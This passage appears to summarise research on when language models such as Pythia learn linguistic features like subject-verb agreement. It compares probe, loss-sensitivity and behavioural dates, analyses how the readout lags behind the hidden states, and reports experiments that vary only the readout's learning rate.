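Taking the first peak of an energy curve biases the date early, because about 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak. The researchers compare this date with the steepest rise in the whole selectivity curve, which doesn't have that bias. The half-area date is biased late, because energy often stays positive long after its peak.

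Noise could also create early peaks. For verb meanings in Pythia-410M, the energy event comes almost 60 times earlier than the rise in selectivity, but the energy is so low that a small fluctuation could pass for a peak. The rule for a clear peak doesn't fully prevent this, because it first rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1.

Part of speech has the cleanest curves, with exactly one peak in every layer of both models. It is also the only task where energy doesn't come first in either model. The events coincide in Pythia-410M, and in Pythia-1B selectivity rises first in 13 of 16 layers. The claim that the loss generally leads the probe is therefore weaker than the count of 11 out of 12 suggests.

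The energy curves are more informative after a probe curve levels off. For the task of predicting how common a word is, Concept Energy falls after an early peak and rises again late in training, while the probe's score stays roughly level. So a flat probe curve doesn't show that the loss has stopped influencing the subspace.

### Three dates for subject–verb agreement

Wang and colleagues dated three of the four events for agreement in Pythia-410M.

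| Event | Measurement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | steepest rise in the probe's selectivity | 297 |
| Loss sensitivity | first clear peak in Concept Energy | 357 |
| Behaviour | steepest rise in BLiMP agreement accuracy | 1,414 |

The decodability and loss dates are too close to separate. The behavioural date is about four times as late as the loss date and nearly five times as late as the decodability date, a gap of roughly two checkpoint intervals.

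A probe would date agreement more than 1,000 steps before the model reliably chooses the right verb, but the actual gap may be smaller. The date of 1,414 is the geometric midpoint of the interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000, and the steepest rise could have come anywhere in that interval. The probe and BLiMP also use different sentences.

More importantly, the early rise may come partly from the shortcut of looking only at the last word before the verb. The control task corrects for memorising random labels for those words, but not for their real connection with the verb. The probe did not clearly outperform this shortcut until about 1,000 steps, which is much closer to the behavioural date.

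Information can also stay decodable after the output stops reflecting it. Early in training, Pythia's predictions come to resemble overall token frequencies, most closely at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B. The predictions then move away from those frequencies as the models learn to use context, but a probe can still read token frequencies from the hidden states long afterwards.

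### One hidden state and two readouts

The model's output depends on its last hidden state, h, and on the readout, and training changes both. The readout has one row of weights, w, for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product h·w.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model scores "is" above "are". When the researchers apply the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scores higher.

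For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the first is 2 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones. Suppose also that the state after "The keys to the cabinet" is (2, 1).

| Readout | Row for "is" | Row for "are" | Score for "is" | Score for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Final | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

In the early readout, both rows have 0.5 in the first position. Whether the subject is singular or plural therefore changes both scores equally, and "is" scores higher after every subject. On a balanced test, the model would be right half the time, while a probe that reads the first number would always be right.

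A rise in a token's score between two checkpoints can therefore have three sources:

change in score = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Here h and w are the earlier values, and Δh and Δw are the changes in them. Suppose that by the end of training the hidden state for this sentence has become (3, 1) and the row for "are" has gone from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). The score for "are" has then risen from 1.5 to 3.5. The scores alone show only the total increase of 2. The change in the hidden state accounts for 0.5 of it, the change in the readout for 1, and the interaction between the two changes for the remaining 0.5.

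### When the readout reorganises

The researchers tracked the readout through training by fitting a crosscoder to its weights at 32 checkpoints, using each token's row in place of a hidden state. A feature might then represent what the rows for a group of related words have in common. The length of the feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint shows how strongly it can change those words' scores.

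The crosscoders explained 81–92% of the variance in the readouts of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. On average, a row at one checkpoint used about 1–2% of the features.

The researchers then combined six measures of change, including how far the decoder vectors rotate and how much their lengths change. They used a geometric mean, which is high only when several kinds of change happen together. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. As a check, they shifted each measure in time independently and found that peaks this high were rare. With simpler measures that don't use a crosscoder, the largest movement came slightly earlier, at the checkpoint pair ending at step 256 or 512.

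In OLMo 2 7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, about 1–3% of the way through its main training stage. But this peak wasn't clearly higher than those in the shifted data (p = 0.12), so the evidence for a distinct period of reorganisation comes mainly from Pythia.

Probes begin to detect word meaning in the readout at about the same time. These probes were trained on the rows of Pythia-160M's readout to recognise 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Their median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training, and for 33 categories the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. From step 512 onwards, the probes did better than a classifier that used only superficial properties of the tokens, such as frequency and length.

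Pythia-410M's behavioural accuracy on agreement rises between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which overlaps with this period, so some of the rise could come from the readout. The timing alone can't establish this, because probe scores and new features are also changing then, and the learning rate peaks at around step 1,430.

### The gap between probe and output

The researchers tested Pythia-6.9B on simple agreement sentences such as the one about the keys. By step 512, a linear probe on the last hidden state was close to perfect, while the model's choices between the two verb forms were still at chance. A probe given only which words were in the prompt also stayed near chance. None of the nouns in the test sentences appeared in the probe's training data, so the first probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising which nouns were plural.

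A slow readout explains at most part of this gap. The researchers also applied the readouts from the other intermediate checkpoints to the same early hidden states, and even the best of them performed at chance. At step 512, the hidden states evidently encoded the subject's number along directions that none of these readouts used to choose between the verbs, so the states themselves had to change before the model could make the verb agree with the subject.

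The comparison also favours the probe. A probe uses labelled examples to find the best direction for one distinction, whereas the model has to use the difference between two rows of a readout that serves its whole vocabulary. The probe would therefore often detect a distinction before the model's output reflected it, even if the readout developed as quickly as the representations.

At step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, applying the final readout to the early hidden states raises agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But when the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on the final readout's orientation, which makes the example of the keys weaker evidence that the readout was lagging. The rotation itself might cause some of the drop, since it aligns the whole vocabulary and could misplace the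 few rows that matter for agreement.

The evidence for a lag is stronger for ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable on average. Later readouts still gave lower loss after the researchers had aligned them.

### Varying only the readout's learning rate

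To test whether how fast the readout learns affects these dates, the researchers trained models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three runs started from the same weights and differed only in the learning rate of the readout. A fourth kept the normal rate but halved the warm-up.

| Readout learning rate | Step at which the median readout feature peaks | Step by which output accuracy catches up with the probe |
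|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 1,024 |

Both the probe and the model's output were scored on predicting which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. Early in training, the gap between their accuracies was larger when the readout learned more slowly, but it closed by the same checkpoint in the runs with normal and fast readouts. Halving the warm-up didn't change when the features peaked.

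The faster readout also put the model's validation loss 1.20 nats below the normal run's after 0.27 billion tokens, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. Someone who compared only the runs' outputs early on could conclude that one training recipe was much better, when it mostly sped up the readout.

This is the most direct evidence that a behavioural date depends partly on the readout, because the researchers changed the readout's speed and the timing shifted. But a faster readout also changes the gradients that the other layers receive, and so the hidden states they learn to produce, which means the experiment doesn't isolate the readout's effect. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the readout made up about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The task was token frequency, so it remains untested whether a faster readout would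 make a larger model get "The keys to the cabinet are" right earlier in training.
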